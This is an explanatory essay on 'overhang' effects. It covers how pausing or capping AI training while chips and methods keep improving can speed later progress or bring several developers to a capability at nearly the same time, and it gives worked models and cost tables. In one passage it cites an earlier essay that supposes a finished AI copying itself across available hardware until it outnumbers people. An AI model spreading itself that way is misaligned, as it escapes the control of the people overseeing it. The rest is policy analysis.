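# Overhang Effects: Why Delaying a Technology Can Bring Several Developers to It at Nearly the Same Time

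## What is an overhang, and what is claimed about pauses?

An overhang is the difference between what the developers of a technology have built and what they could quickly build with the inputs now available. It grows when a law or a joint decision holds the technology back while the inputs keep improving. Most writing on overhangs concerns artificial intelligence, where the input is usually computing power and the difference is called a compute overhang, or a hardware overhang in older texts. Overhangs are the basis of a common objection that a pause might postpone a dangerous capability but make it arrive more abruptly, or bring more developers to it at about the same time.

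Suppose two companies, A and B, build AI systems, and A is a year ahead. A law then bans all progress in AI everywhere for five years. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses such a ban to introduce the problem. The law doesn't restrict chipmakers, so chips keep getting cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same budget buys four times as much computing when the ban ends as it did at the start, and both companies can afford a far larger system than anyone has built. Is A still a year ahead?

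Developers train a modern AI system by running a very large body of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. The total number of arithmetic operations in this process is the system's training compute. Developers have made AI systems more capable largely by increasing training compute, which has grown roughly a hundred-millionfold since 2010, according to *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*.

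Algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve the same capability with less computing. Its effect multiplies with that of cheaper chips. If researchers halve the computing that a given capability needs during the five-year ban, A's fourfold purchase is equivalent to eight times the old one. It is harder to say how much each factor has contributed in practice. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman asked how much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, a system would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of computing, but he left the question open.

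The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date. The leader is the developer at the frontier, and a follower is one behind it. There are two ways to measure the distance between them. The capability gap is the difference in capability at one date, and the lag is the calendar time between the leader and the follower reaching the same capability. They can move separately. Let one number stand for computing and methods together, and put A at 100 and B at 50. If B doubles its number every year, it needs a year to reach A's present level. If B doubles every three months, it needs three months, though the gap today is the same. In general

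lag = log₂(leader's level ÷ follower's level) × follower's doubling time.

So a lag can shrink merely because the follower is moving faster.

### Faster progress and closer rivals

People who warn about overhangs make two claims, often together. The speed claim is that progress is unusually fast after a pause. The spread claim is that several developers reach the same capability at nearly the same time. Either claim can be true while the other is false, as the example of the two companies shows.

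Suppose again that A is at 100, B is at 50, and the normal pace is one doubling a year. When the ban ends, A's engineers immediately use the cheaper chips to reach 400. B has the money for the same jump, but its engineers have never run a job of that size and need a year to learn how. The frontier has made two years' worth of progress almost immediately, so the speed claim holds. B reaches 400 a year after A, the same lag as before. During that year, A's lead in capability is larger than it ever was before the ban.

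Suppose instead that the law allows progress up to a ceiling of 100, the level A has already reached. B keeps working, reaches 100 after a year and waits there with A. If the government then raises the ceiling slowly enough that the frontier moves at its old pace of one doubling a year, both companies reach 200 together, and A loses its lead without any burst of progress.

The worrying combination requires B to be level with A when the ceiling is lifted, and both to have access to a stock of cheap computing. They then reach 400 within weeks of each other. It is also possible that neither claim holds. If A and B resume at their old pace and the same distance apart, the ban's only effect is to delay every date by five years.

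In AI Impacts' essay, Stein-Perlman said the speed claim required two conditions. First, the restriction has to end suddenly, or developers have to find a way round it. Second, developers have to be able to catch up with where they would have been, rather than resume progress at the old rate. He thought the truth lay somewhere between catching up fully and resuming at the old rate, but he did not know where. He also suggested measuring an overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute, so the fourfold saving in the example is about 0.6 orders of magnitude. He thought some ways of slowing AI leave little or no overhang, such as making computing more expensive or letting fewer ideas leak between developers.

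The spread claim instead requires the follower to gain on the leader, during the pause or just after it. Cheap chips are only one way for that to happen. In the example with the ceiling, B caught up without an overhang.

### How the word changed its meaning

The term "overhang" came before the argument about pauses. Several AI researchers had forecast, in one version or another, that cheap hardware would soon exceed the processing power of the human brain and that human-level AI would follow within about two decades. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from this forecast and asked what would happen if the hardware came on time but the software did not.

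After presenting the paper, which he co-wrote, Sandberg (2010) summarized its argument in *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford, leaving little for a second copy, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the obstacle, computers will have passed the level of the brain long before anyone finds the last missing idea. When someone finds it, there will already be enough machines to run many copies of the new system, or faster and bigger versions of it. Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang. Human-level AI would therefore arrive gradually if it came early and sharply if it came late, and he thought it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth.

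He had some reason to take the software case seriously. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suggested slowing Moore's law, the steady doubling of what chips can do, as one possible remedy, though he doubted that anyone would want to.

Sandberg expected a sharp transition to bring "strong first-mover advantages", which is close to the opposite of the claim that delay brings several developers to a technology at nearly the same time. The spare machines are useful only to those who have the software, and on the first day only one project has it. This argument also doesn't involve a pause.

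The phrase spread in this sense. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes a warning that the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than human-level intelligence requires. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a "computing overhang" that could arise if the algorithms prove very hard to find while computing power keeps doubling. The finished AI could then copy itself across the available hardware until it outnumbered people.

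Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also of 2014, discusses the speed of that transition at length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom modelled the growth of a machine's intelligence as the effort going into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how little it improves for a given effort. Hardware could have low recalcitrance, since a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. One member of the group was unconvinced and asked why the project would not have bought the hardware already, if it is cheap and useful and can partly replace good software. In other words, an overhang needs some reason for developers to leave a useful resource unused. This is a good objection to the 2014 version, but it is weaker when a law forbids developers to use the resource, because the law is then their reason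 for leaving it unused.

AI Impacts' wiki page *Hardware overhang* (2018) still uses the older sense of the term. It defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists by the time somebody develops the software, so that soon after the first such system there are probably a great many. The definition refers to many copies of a system, which are easy to confuse with systems from many independent developers.

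Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then used the idea to argue for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) early. OpenAI uses the term to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. His February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, considers how soon AGI will come and how fast the "takeoff" from there to much more powerful successors will be. Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was a short wait and a slow takeoff. He argued that a shorter wait made a slow takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang". The essay also suggests that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing for new models. If chips kept improving, such a limit could build up the overhang he wanted to avoid.

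Within a year, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to expand the supply of chips. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* called this a contradiction because more chips mean more overhang. That is only partly right, since chips that go straight into the next training run are not spare. New chips add to the overhang only if developers hold some back or could quickly move them from other uses. A better reason to call Altman inconsistent is that a much larger supply of computing could speed up the takeoff he had wanted to keep slow.

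In *Taboo compute overhang*, written in March 2023, Stein-Perlman reported that researchers were using several definitions of "overhang" with no consensus, and that friends he had asked gave him different answers. The main division is between running systems and training them, as an exchange under his later essay shows. One reader thought that much of the talk of overhang was really about running systems, because GPT-4 had probably taken about 10,000 specialised chips to train and could run on about eight, so whoever can train such a system can also run a great many copies. The reply on AI Impacts agreed that people had used the word this way but said the usage had become less common. The newer sense concerns how much larger the largest training run could quickly become if developers wanted it to and the rules allowed it.

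In the older sense, an overhang benefits whoever builds human-level AI, once they have built it. In the newer sense, it can benefit every developer with the money and skill for a larger training run, at any stage of development. Only the newer sense bears directly on how many developers reach a technology at nearly the same time.

### The pause debate and the first statements of the spread claim

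In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months. Forecasters and people worried about AI risk debated pauses later that year. *Pause For Thought*, an overview of that debate, gives compute overhang as one of two main objections to a simple pause. The argument is that a pause might slow algorithmic progress very slightly, since researchers would have fewer large systems to test ideas on, but would not slow hardware progress at all. The speed claim is that when the pause ended, companies would rush to use the accumulated advances, and six months of gradual progress would come as one jump.

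The other objection in the overview is called "burning timeline in a race". If American companies pause and Chinese ones do not, the Chinese companies catch up. Within one country, careless companies can catch up with careful ones in the same way. This is a form of the spread claim, but it applies even without an overhang, as long as someone does not pause.

Nora Belrose, a participant who opposed a pause, expected that as other countries caught up, political pressure would mount in the pausing countries to end the restriction quickly. A sudden end is one of Stein-Perlman's two conditions for a burst of progress. If she is right, rivals catching up can cause fast progress later, and a government cannot count on lifting a pause gradually, even if it planned to.

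*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) makes a slightly older version of the spread claim that does depend on cheap hardware. At first, only one or a few companies or nations with large budgets will be able to build a superintelligent AI, one far beyond the best human minds. If hardware then keeps getting cheaper, more organisations will be able to afford it, including small teams and, in the worst case he considered, anyone with a personal computer. McAleese expected this to make races between developers worse and coordination harder. He therefore suggested that large, well-funded teams might buy enough hardware to be first, but conceded that this could hasten the technology and leave less time to make it safe. His argument doesn't involve a ban, but the number of possible builders grows only while those who could already build the AI have not done so, and a pause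 would impose that delay by law.

Stein-Perlman made the claim about pauses most directly in a footnote to AI Impacts' essay. He wrote that an artificial cap on training compute can increase "multipolarity" among AI companies, meaning that more of them are near the frontier with less time between them. He treated this as equivalent to using up the leaders' lead time. He put it in a footnote because he counted overhang as a further drawback of a cap, in addition to the lost lead.

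Neither author measured anything. McAleese's argument shows who could afford to take part but gives little indication of how far apart they would finish, since a small team with cheap chips may still lack the methods. Stein-Perlman's argument holds only if followers can use the time under the cap to get closer to the leader.

In 2026 these questions became practical ones for AI companies. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for the industry to coordinate the pace of its progress. A company considering a pause has to judge how much of its lead will be left when it resumes.

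## How can a pause shrink the time between the first developer and the next?

Suppose the two AI companies, A and B, stop all work on more capable systems on the same day and later restart together. This time A is six months ahead when they stop. Whether A keeps that lead depends on how the two companies restart. Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts describes two simple models. In the jump-back model, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause, and each developer jumps to it as soon as the pause ends. In the old-rate model, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a one-year pause delays every developer by one year.

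The lag differs between the two models. Suppose the pause lasts 36 months and that, without it, A would have reached a milestone at month 18 and B at month 24, counting from the day they stopped. In the jump-back model, both companies reach it almost as soon as the pause ends, so the lag is close to zero. The same is true of everything else both would have built by month 36. But if A would have built something at month 40 and B at month 46, they still build it in those months. A therefore keeps its six-month lead at the frontier, and the lag shrinks only for capabilities inside the overhang.

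In the old-rate model, A reaches the milestone at month 54 and B at month 60. Both dates are three years later than they would be without the pause, and the lag is still six months.

The jump-back model fits a pause quite well if the law forbids companies to release new systems but lets them keep training. As Stein-Perlman noted, companies can still learn how to make more powerful systems if most of what they learn comes from training. When the law lapses, A and B can both release everything they built during the pause, so the public could get several years' worth of systems from both companies in the same week.

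Stein-Perlman thought it unrealistic to expect AI progress to return fully to its old curve after a ban on training, because the ban would interrupt much of what helps companies improve their systems. He expected a training run of 10^28 operations to go better if the company had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier, though he did not know how much better. Companies also use AI tools in their own research, and regularly improving their systems brings them revenue, investment, staff and data.

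### Growing research capacity

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out a case between the two extremes, in which a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, even while its research is on hold. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. Research capacity, Gan's term for computing power after this adjustment, therefore doubles every year. The results depend heavily on these growth rates, which are assumed for the scenario.

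To reach a given milestone, the laboratory has to put in a fixed total of research capacity, added up over the months. A pause takes some months out of the sum. Each month after the pause then counts for more than a month it replaces, because capacity has grown in the meantime. The laboratory makes up part of the lost time without ever making a sudden jump. In slightly simplified notation, Gan's formula for the new date is

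e^(gp) = e^(gt) + C, where C = e^(gz) × (e^(gd) − 1).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- t is the month in which the laboratory would have reached the milestone without a pause.
- p is the month in which it reaches the milestone with the pause.
- z is the month in which the pause begins, and d is its length in months.
- g is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, and e is the constant 2.718 on which natural logarithms rest.
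- C stands for the research that the laboratory would have done during the pause and now has to do later.

The formula applies to milestones that were still ahead when the pause began. If capacity doubles every year, e^(gt) equals 2^(t/12), the factor by which capacity has grown between month 0 and month t. Suppose a laboratory pauses for 12 months from month 0 and would otherwise have reached its milestone at month 18, when its capacity would have grown by a factor of 2.83. The pause adds a C of 1, so the laboratory reaches the milestone when capacity is 3.83 times its starting level, a little after month 23. The 12-month pause therefore delays the milestone by about five months.

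Gan also assumes that AI systems help with the research, so that the same computing power produces ten times as much progress at the end of the period he models as at the start. This help doesn't appear in the formula because its effect cancels out. A laboratory that has paused passes through the same capabilities in the same order and gets the same help at each one.

The two simple models are the extreme cases of this formula. As g falls to zero, p becomes t + d, which is the old-rate model. If g is very large, the laboratory reaches its milestone at the original date or the end of the pause, whichever is later, which is the jump-back model. Stein-Perlman left open which point between these extremes is right. In Gan's model, that depends on how fast research capacity grows. This is only a partial answer, because the model leaves out the experience, revenue and staff that a company might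 lose during a pause.

### Two developers that pause together

Gan models a single laboratory and represents its rival only by a deadline. This example applies the formula to two developers, so its results are not from Gan's paper. It assumes that A and B each do their own research, that both pause at month 0, and that research capacity grows equally fast at both. The milestone is again due at month 18 for A and month 24 for B. The lags, in months, are as follows.

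| Length of the pause | Jump-back model | Capacity doubles every year | Old-rate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 months | 6 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 24 months | 0 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 36 months | 0 | 1.9 | 6 |
| 60 months | 0 | 0.6 | 6 |

The lag shrinks because B has a fixed amount of research left to do when A reaches the milestone. Without a pause, that research takes B six months. After a 36-month pause, A reaches the milestone at about month 39.6, when both companies have roughly three times the research capacity they would have had at the same stage without a pause. B therefore finishes in about a third of the time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also gives 39.6 months for a leading country that waits out a 36-month pause, which is a check on A's date.

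A 12-month pause reduces the lag in Gan's model but not in the jump-back model. In the jump-back model, a capability due after the pause arrives on its original date, and this milestone was due at month 18. In Gan's model, the pause also affects capabilities due after it ends, but the effect gradually fades.

A pause shortens the lag between developers most for the capabilities that were closest when it began. Suppose the pause lasts 36 months. If A was one month from a capability when the pause began and B was seven months from it, the lag afterwards is about 0.9 months. For a milestone that A and B would have reached at months 60 and 66 without the pause, the lag is about 5.1 months. By month 60 capacity would have grown by a factor of 32 anyway, and the research missed during the pause is small by comparison. If the dangerous capability is still many years away, even a long pause may leave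 the lag at that point nearly unchanged.

In this model, faster progress and shorter lags have the same cause. After the 36-month pause, A passes the milestone about three and a half times as fast as it would have without the pause. B is also moving faster than it would have been, so it reaches the milestone soon after A. When two developers stop together and keep growing equally fast, a pause shortens the lag between them if and only if it speeds up their progress.

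### What the leader still has

Although the pause shortens the lag, B is as far behind A in capability when A reaches the milestone as it would have been without the pause. By month 39.6, each company has done exactly as much research as it would have done by month 18 without a pause, because both lost the same months and the later growth in capacity multiplied their research by the same factor. The lag is shorter because both companies are now progressing faster, so B needs less time to cover the remaining distance to the milestone.

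Gan makes a similar distinction for two countries in the paper on agreements. While both keep to a pause, the capability gap between them stays fixed, but growth in computing means the follower could close it sooner.

The shorter lag gives A less time to use its advantage. Suppose A wants to use its better system to find and repair weaknesses in other people's software before B has a system that can exploit them. If the owners of that software need four months to install the repairs, a lag of six months is long enough but a lag of 1.9 months is not. If the work is mostly running A's system, the extra computing power speeds that up too, and A may lose little. The shorter lag matters most for tasks that depend on people, factories or governments, because cheaper chips do little to speed them up.

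The common statement that several developers will arrive "at nearly the same time" is somewhat misleading, because their arrival dates can be close together even if one developer has far better systems than everyone else on each of those dates.

### When a joint pause leaves the lag unchanged or lengthens it

The example assumes that A and B gain research capacity at the same rate. Suppose instead that B's capacity doubles only every two years, perhaps because it has less money for new chips, but that B would still have reached its milestone at month 24 without a pause. A 12-month pause then increases the lag from 6 months to 7.3, and a 36-month pause still leaves it at 6.9. Only a longer pause shortens the lag, with a 60-month pause reducing it to 4.7 months.

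If B gains no capacity during a 36-month pause, it reaches the milestone 36 months later than it would have, at month 60. A still reaches it at month 39.6, so the lag between them grows from 6 months to 20.4. A joint pause can therefore protect a leader very well if only the leader keeps buying computers.

The developers also have to be free to use their new capacity when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory normally devotes half of its computing power to making its systems more capable. Its computing power quadruples during a one-year pause, so an eighth of the new total equals half of the old. If the laboratory limits itself to an eighth from then on, it reaches every milestone exactly a year late. If a regulator held both A and B to this share, they would reach the example's milestone at months 30 and 36, still six months apart.

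A government might not be able to hold them to it. Stein-Perlman listed several ways a limit on training might end abruptly. A law might expire without renewal, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after being shocked by a foreign rival's progress. An abrupt end lets both companies use all their spare capacity at once.

Experience could make the lag longer or shorter. If only A has completed very large training runs, the lag after the pause depends mainly on how long B's engineers need to learn, and cheaper chips may not shorten that time much. But if a three-year pause leaves neither company with recent experience at the necessary scale, A's old skill may be less useful. Stein-Perlman asked, but did not settle, what prevents companies from increasing their training compute almost at will. The answer would help show which effect is larger.

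The example also leaves out what B learns from A. In Gan's paper on agreements, the follower gets about four fifths of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and the rest from its own research. Cheap computing alone would help such a follower less than it helps B here.

### Followers that keep working under a ceiling

The calculation so far has assumed that everyone stops. Under a ceiling at A's present level, A stops but B can keep working, and B can close the capability gap completely if the ceiling lasts long enough for B to reach that level.

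The number of developers waiting at the ceiling depends on how long the ceiling lasts. Suppose three followers have catch-up times of 6, 15 and 40 months. After one year, one follower has reached A's level. After two years, two have, and the last is still 16 months short. A five-year ceiling brings all four companies to the same level, provided that each has the money and the methods to get there. Falling prices would shorten the catch-up times.

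How much a ceiling narrows the gap depends on whether it limits capability or training compute. A limit on capability stops A from improving its systems by any means, while a limit on training compute still lets A build more capable systems by finding better methods. B can then reach the same amount of computing and still be behind. Suppose A's level is twice B's and B is one year behind, half because A has larger training runs and half because it has better methods. If both companies improve their methods equally fast under the rule, B will still be about six months behind once it also trains at the permitted maximum.

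A would keep more of its lead if it moved staff and money from larger runs to better methods while under the ceiling. Stein-Perlman thought this was unlikely to make much difference. He doubted that research staff could switch so easily, and he pointed out that companies discover some improvements only by working at a larger scale.

A developer waiting at a capability ceiling can also prepare for the day the ceiling is lifted. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, includes a temporary pause on improving frontier systems, during which companies might have to use all their computing power to serve customers and leave none for training. The document identifies two main weaknesses in this plan. Companies could produce training data and store it for later, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing systems more cheaply. A leading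 developer might use both to prepare for a very large first training run after the pause. Its systems would be no better than its rivals' on the last day of the pause, but it could pull ahead soon after.

The effect of the same proposal also depends on which companies it covers. As written, the rule applies to "frontier AI companies". If the law counts B as one of them, B stops too, as in the earlier example of a joint pause. If B is small enough to fall outside the definition, it can train until it reaches the frontier. A legislator might exempt small companies simply to spare them paperwork, and so allow them to catch up with the companies that had to stop.

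Some people want followers to catch up. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on Plan A, a proposal by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power over more companies and countries. As Gan summarizes it, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

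The crowding is an intended part of the plan. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, and lists four principles. One is to let several companies in several countries reach comparable capabilities. Another is to publish the training methods and designs used in frontier data centres, which would give followers much of the knowledge they lack. In Rodriguez and Cox's account of the interview, Kokotajlo objects to a monopoly or oligopoly on AI because a few chief executives, or one president, could end up in control of it.

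Five years is ten times the lag in the example of A and B, and published methods would shorten catch-up times further, so the plan's prediction that several developers will be at the ceiling by 2040 is reasonable. But *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, calls the prediction controversial, and the reviewer is about 70% confident that the plan would lead to a multipolar world. Even with open research and plenty of time, a follower needs enough computing power to use what it has learned.

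### Newcomers that could not afford to take part before

Falling costs can also add developers that were not competing when the pause began, as McAleese argued. These developers may not finish close behind the leader, though, because the leader can buy cheap machines too.

Suppose developer A's $1 billion training run was the largest before the pause, and the cost of repeating it halves every year. After three years, it costs $125 million. A newcomer with that much money can now match A's old record if it has the methods and can find people to run the job. But A still has $1 billion to spend, which now buys a run eight times as large, so A may already be moving past that record.

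How close the newcomer is to A afterwards depends on how much A gains from the larger run. Stein-Perlman sketched two opposite possibilities for a company with a great deal of money. Either it can turn the money efficiently into computing power and capability, or a run far larger than any before brings almost no additional benefit. He was considering what a sudden increase in spending could achieve, but the same possibilities also matter for entry. If money buys capability efficiently, A's eightfold advantage puts it well ahead of the newcomer when development restarts. If very large runs bring little benefit at first, A has no good use for most of its billion, and companies with small and large budgets will all be near the old record until someone learns how to go further.

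New entrants can become close rivals only if the lower price is available to outsiders, and not just to companies with long-term contracts for the best chips. They also need access to methods that leading companies may keep secret, and the leader must be unable to turn its larger budget into a large lead straight away.

McAleese saw slower hardware progress as one way to keep the number of builders small. Slower progress would also weaken the effect in the example of A and B, since the lag between them shrinks only if research capacity grows during the pause. A follower could still catch up under a ceiling, though slower hardware progress could delay it.

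### The conditions for closer rivals

A pause by all the leading developers can bring rivals closer together in three ways. Any one of them is enough, but each works only under its own conditions.

| What happens during the pause | Effect on the lag | Effect on the capability gap | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers stop, while research capacity grows | Shrinks, mostly for capabilities that were already close | Stays the same when the leader reaches a given milestone | The follower's capacity grows about as fast as the leader's, and both can use the new capacity soon after the pause |
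| Followers keep working under a ceiling | Can fall to zero | Can fall to zero | The ceiling is close to the leader's level and outlasts the follower's catch-up time, and the leader has no large store of unused improvements |
| Falling costs let newcomers take part | New developers may appear close behind the leader | Depends on how much the leader gains from a larger budget | Newcomers can get the chips, methods and staff, and the leader cannot quickly outspend them |

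A real pause could combine these effects. For example, B might keep working under a three-year ceiling but still be a little short of it when the government lifts the limit. With the research capacity available when the ceiling began, B would have needed three months to cover the remaining distance. Capacity is now eight times as large, so B needs about eleven days. A can do as much research in those eleven days as it once did in three months, so it still has better systems than B. The ceiling has removed most of A's original lead in capability, and the growth in computing has reduced the remaining lag from months to days.

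## What keeps improving during a pause, and what stops?

Suppose a government bans training runs above a certain size and leaves everything else alone. Chipmakers can still sell chips, researchers can run small experiments, and companies can keep serving customers with existing systems. The ban directly stops the growth of the largest runs. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by international experts. At that rate, without a ban, the largest run would be 125 times as big after three years. How much of that increase could a developer make up when the ban ended?

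### Chips and the money to buy them

Cheaper chips would supply only a small part of it. In *Chip performance per dollar*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, estimated that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%). At 49% a year, the same budget buys 3.3 times as much performance after three years. But performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A one-year pause might therefore coincide with a large gain or almost none.

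If chips improved by half each year while training compute grew fivefold, most of the growth must have come from larger budgets, longer runs and using more chips at once. Budgets are still growing, but more slowly. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion spent on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Spending therefore rose 63% in 2025, after tripling in 2024.

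Much of this money pays for chips that serve customers, and a developer could move some of them to training when a ban ended. So the stock of installed chips matters more than their price. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, also by Epoch AI, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power grew threefold in 2025, and that OpenAI's grows around fourfold a year. Quarterly additions of new capacity have grown a little more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

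Suppose a developer's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year during a three-year ban. If the developer then uses the same share of its chips for the same number of weeks as before, its training run can be about 16 times as large. With fourfold annual growth, which is also the rate in Gan's scenario, the run can be 64 times as large. Both figures are below 125, but either would be a very large jump for one training run. They are also rough, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts delivered chips, including any not yet switched on, and most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

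### Better methods

Algorithmic progress could also continue, because small experiments would still be legal. Estimates of how much it reduces the compute needed for training each year range from a factor of three to sixty.

The low figure, a factor of three a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. They considered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists two similar figures: a guess of about four by Dario Amodei and a factor of three from a study of prices. These support the low figure less than they seem to, because the price study measures the cost of using models, and savings there need not match savings in training.

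A later paper roughly doubled the estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b.

Here k is the capability that a given proportional increase in computing adds, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The paper estimates k by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, then uses it to calculate b for other models and measure how quickly b rose. The rise in b cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of six a year, with a 95% range of 2 to 50 across the model families.

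The range is wide because a small error in k changes the result a lot. A rise in b has the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(rise in b ÷ k). For a given rise in b, halving k squares this multiplier, from 6 to 36. The estimate of k was based on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher estimated how quickly the computing needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a series of scores on a combined index of ten tests, he found the first model to reach that score, and then each later model that reached it with less computing than any before. The slope of the line through these models gives the yearly reduction. The median across the scores was a 16-fold reduction per year,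 and an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was about 60-fold.

Some of the individual slopes are hard to believe, as they range from a saving of about 2 times a year to one of about 30,000. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result depended on two models whose makers had used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the calculation without them and got an average of 44 and a median of 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. Shah also objected that developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests, and that newer models often reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computing from training to use. In one of Scher's own comparisons, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba outperformed a larger one released seven and a half months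 earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to use because it produced so much more text.

Scher and Shah disagreed less than their argument suggests. Shah agreed that a factor of three was too low for catching up. They each forecast the saving for one capability level over the year to September 2026. Scher's central figure was 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200, and Shah's was about 13. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with a range of 2 to 50, and warns that the evidence is poor. A factor of three now looks low for catching up, but nobody has good grounds for choosing between 5 and 50.

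### Better data

Some of this saving comes from data, even though researchers usually call all of it algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily and add text that other AI models have written for training. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain more of the saving than better algorithms.

Data quality has no standard unit, so it has no growth rate like that of chips, but spending gives some idea of the effort to improve it. Surge AI, a supplier of training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data and on practice tasks for their models. None of this work requires a large training run, so a company could do it throughout the ban and use the results afterwards.

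### Why catching up costs less than being first

A follower can learn directly from an existing model. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the original model, BERT, using about 3% of BERT's training compute. The follower also knows that the goal is possible, and may know from publications or former employees roughly how the leader reached it. It can therefore skip many experiments that the leader had to run.

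The first developer to reach a level may also have used more computing than it needed to. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the scores. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with roughly a tenth of the computing, by Epoch AI's estimates. Anthropic already had better methods, so the apparent drop came from a difference between the two companies rather than a tenfold improvement in training efficiency that week.

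The low cost of catching up therefore mainly helps us estimate how many developers could match the best system from before the pause. That system would still be in service during a ban on large training runs, so others could learn from its outputs unless its owner prevented them. If nobody has reached the dangerous capability, there is no finished model to learn from. The first developer to reach it would need improvements that work at the frontier, and those may come much more slowly.

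### What a billion-dollar training run would cost later

The table starts with a training run that costs $1 billion on the day the pause begins and shows the cost of reaching the same capability later under three assumptions. In the first cost column, only chips improve, by 49% a year. The other two columns assume that better methods and data also cut the cost each year, by a factor of 3 at the low rate and 16 at the high rate.

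| Time since the pause began | Chips only | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $671 million | $224 million | $42 million |
| 3 years | $302 million | $11 million | $74,000 |
| 5 years | $136 million | $560,000 | $130 |

If chips alone improve, only governments, large companies and the richest start-ups will be able to afford the run even after five years. If methods also improve at the low rate, many more start-ups and some universities could afford it after three years, and a small firm could after five. At the high rate, an ordinary start-up with good investors could afford it after one year, and a private individual could after three. Better methods add far more newcomers than cheaper chips do, so "hardware overhang" is a poor name for this part of the problem.

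The $130 figure is not a serious forecast, because Scher's data cover less than three years and he applied his estimate only to the year ahead. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its own lower guess of a tenfold saving each year. That rate implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart, and their designs don't look different enough to explain that.

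The low and high rates both assume that research continues during the pause. The high rate also assumes that followers can still learn from stronger models and from other developers' work. If governments banned all AI research and could enforce the ban, the costs in the "chips only" column would be better estimates.

The table leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the cost of preparing data, so a newcomer would need more money than it shows. The newcomer might also struggle to rent the chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies could turn a customer away, but an $11 million run is much easier to hide among ordinary business than a $1 billion one. McAleese worried about this loss of visibility because inspectors can find a few large laboratories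 more easily than many small ones. He also thought small teams might have no money for safety staff.

### What developers can't learn from small runs

A ban would stop developers from finding out how their methods work at larger sizes. Many improvements that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, according to an OpenAI researcher cited by Epoch AI. Conversely, training a model to reason step by step would probably have been wasted effort on one as small as GPT-2, but it became very useful with larger models.

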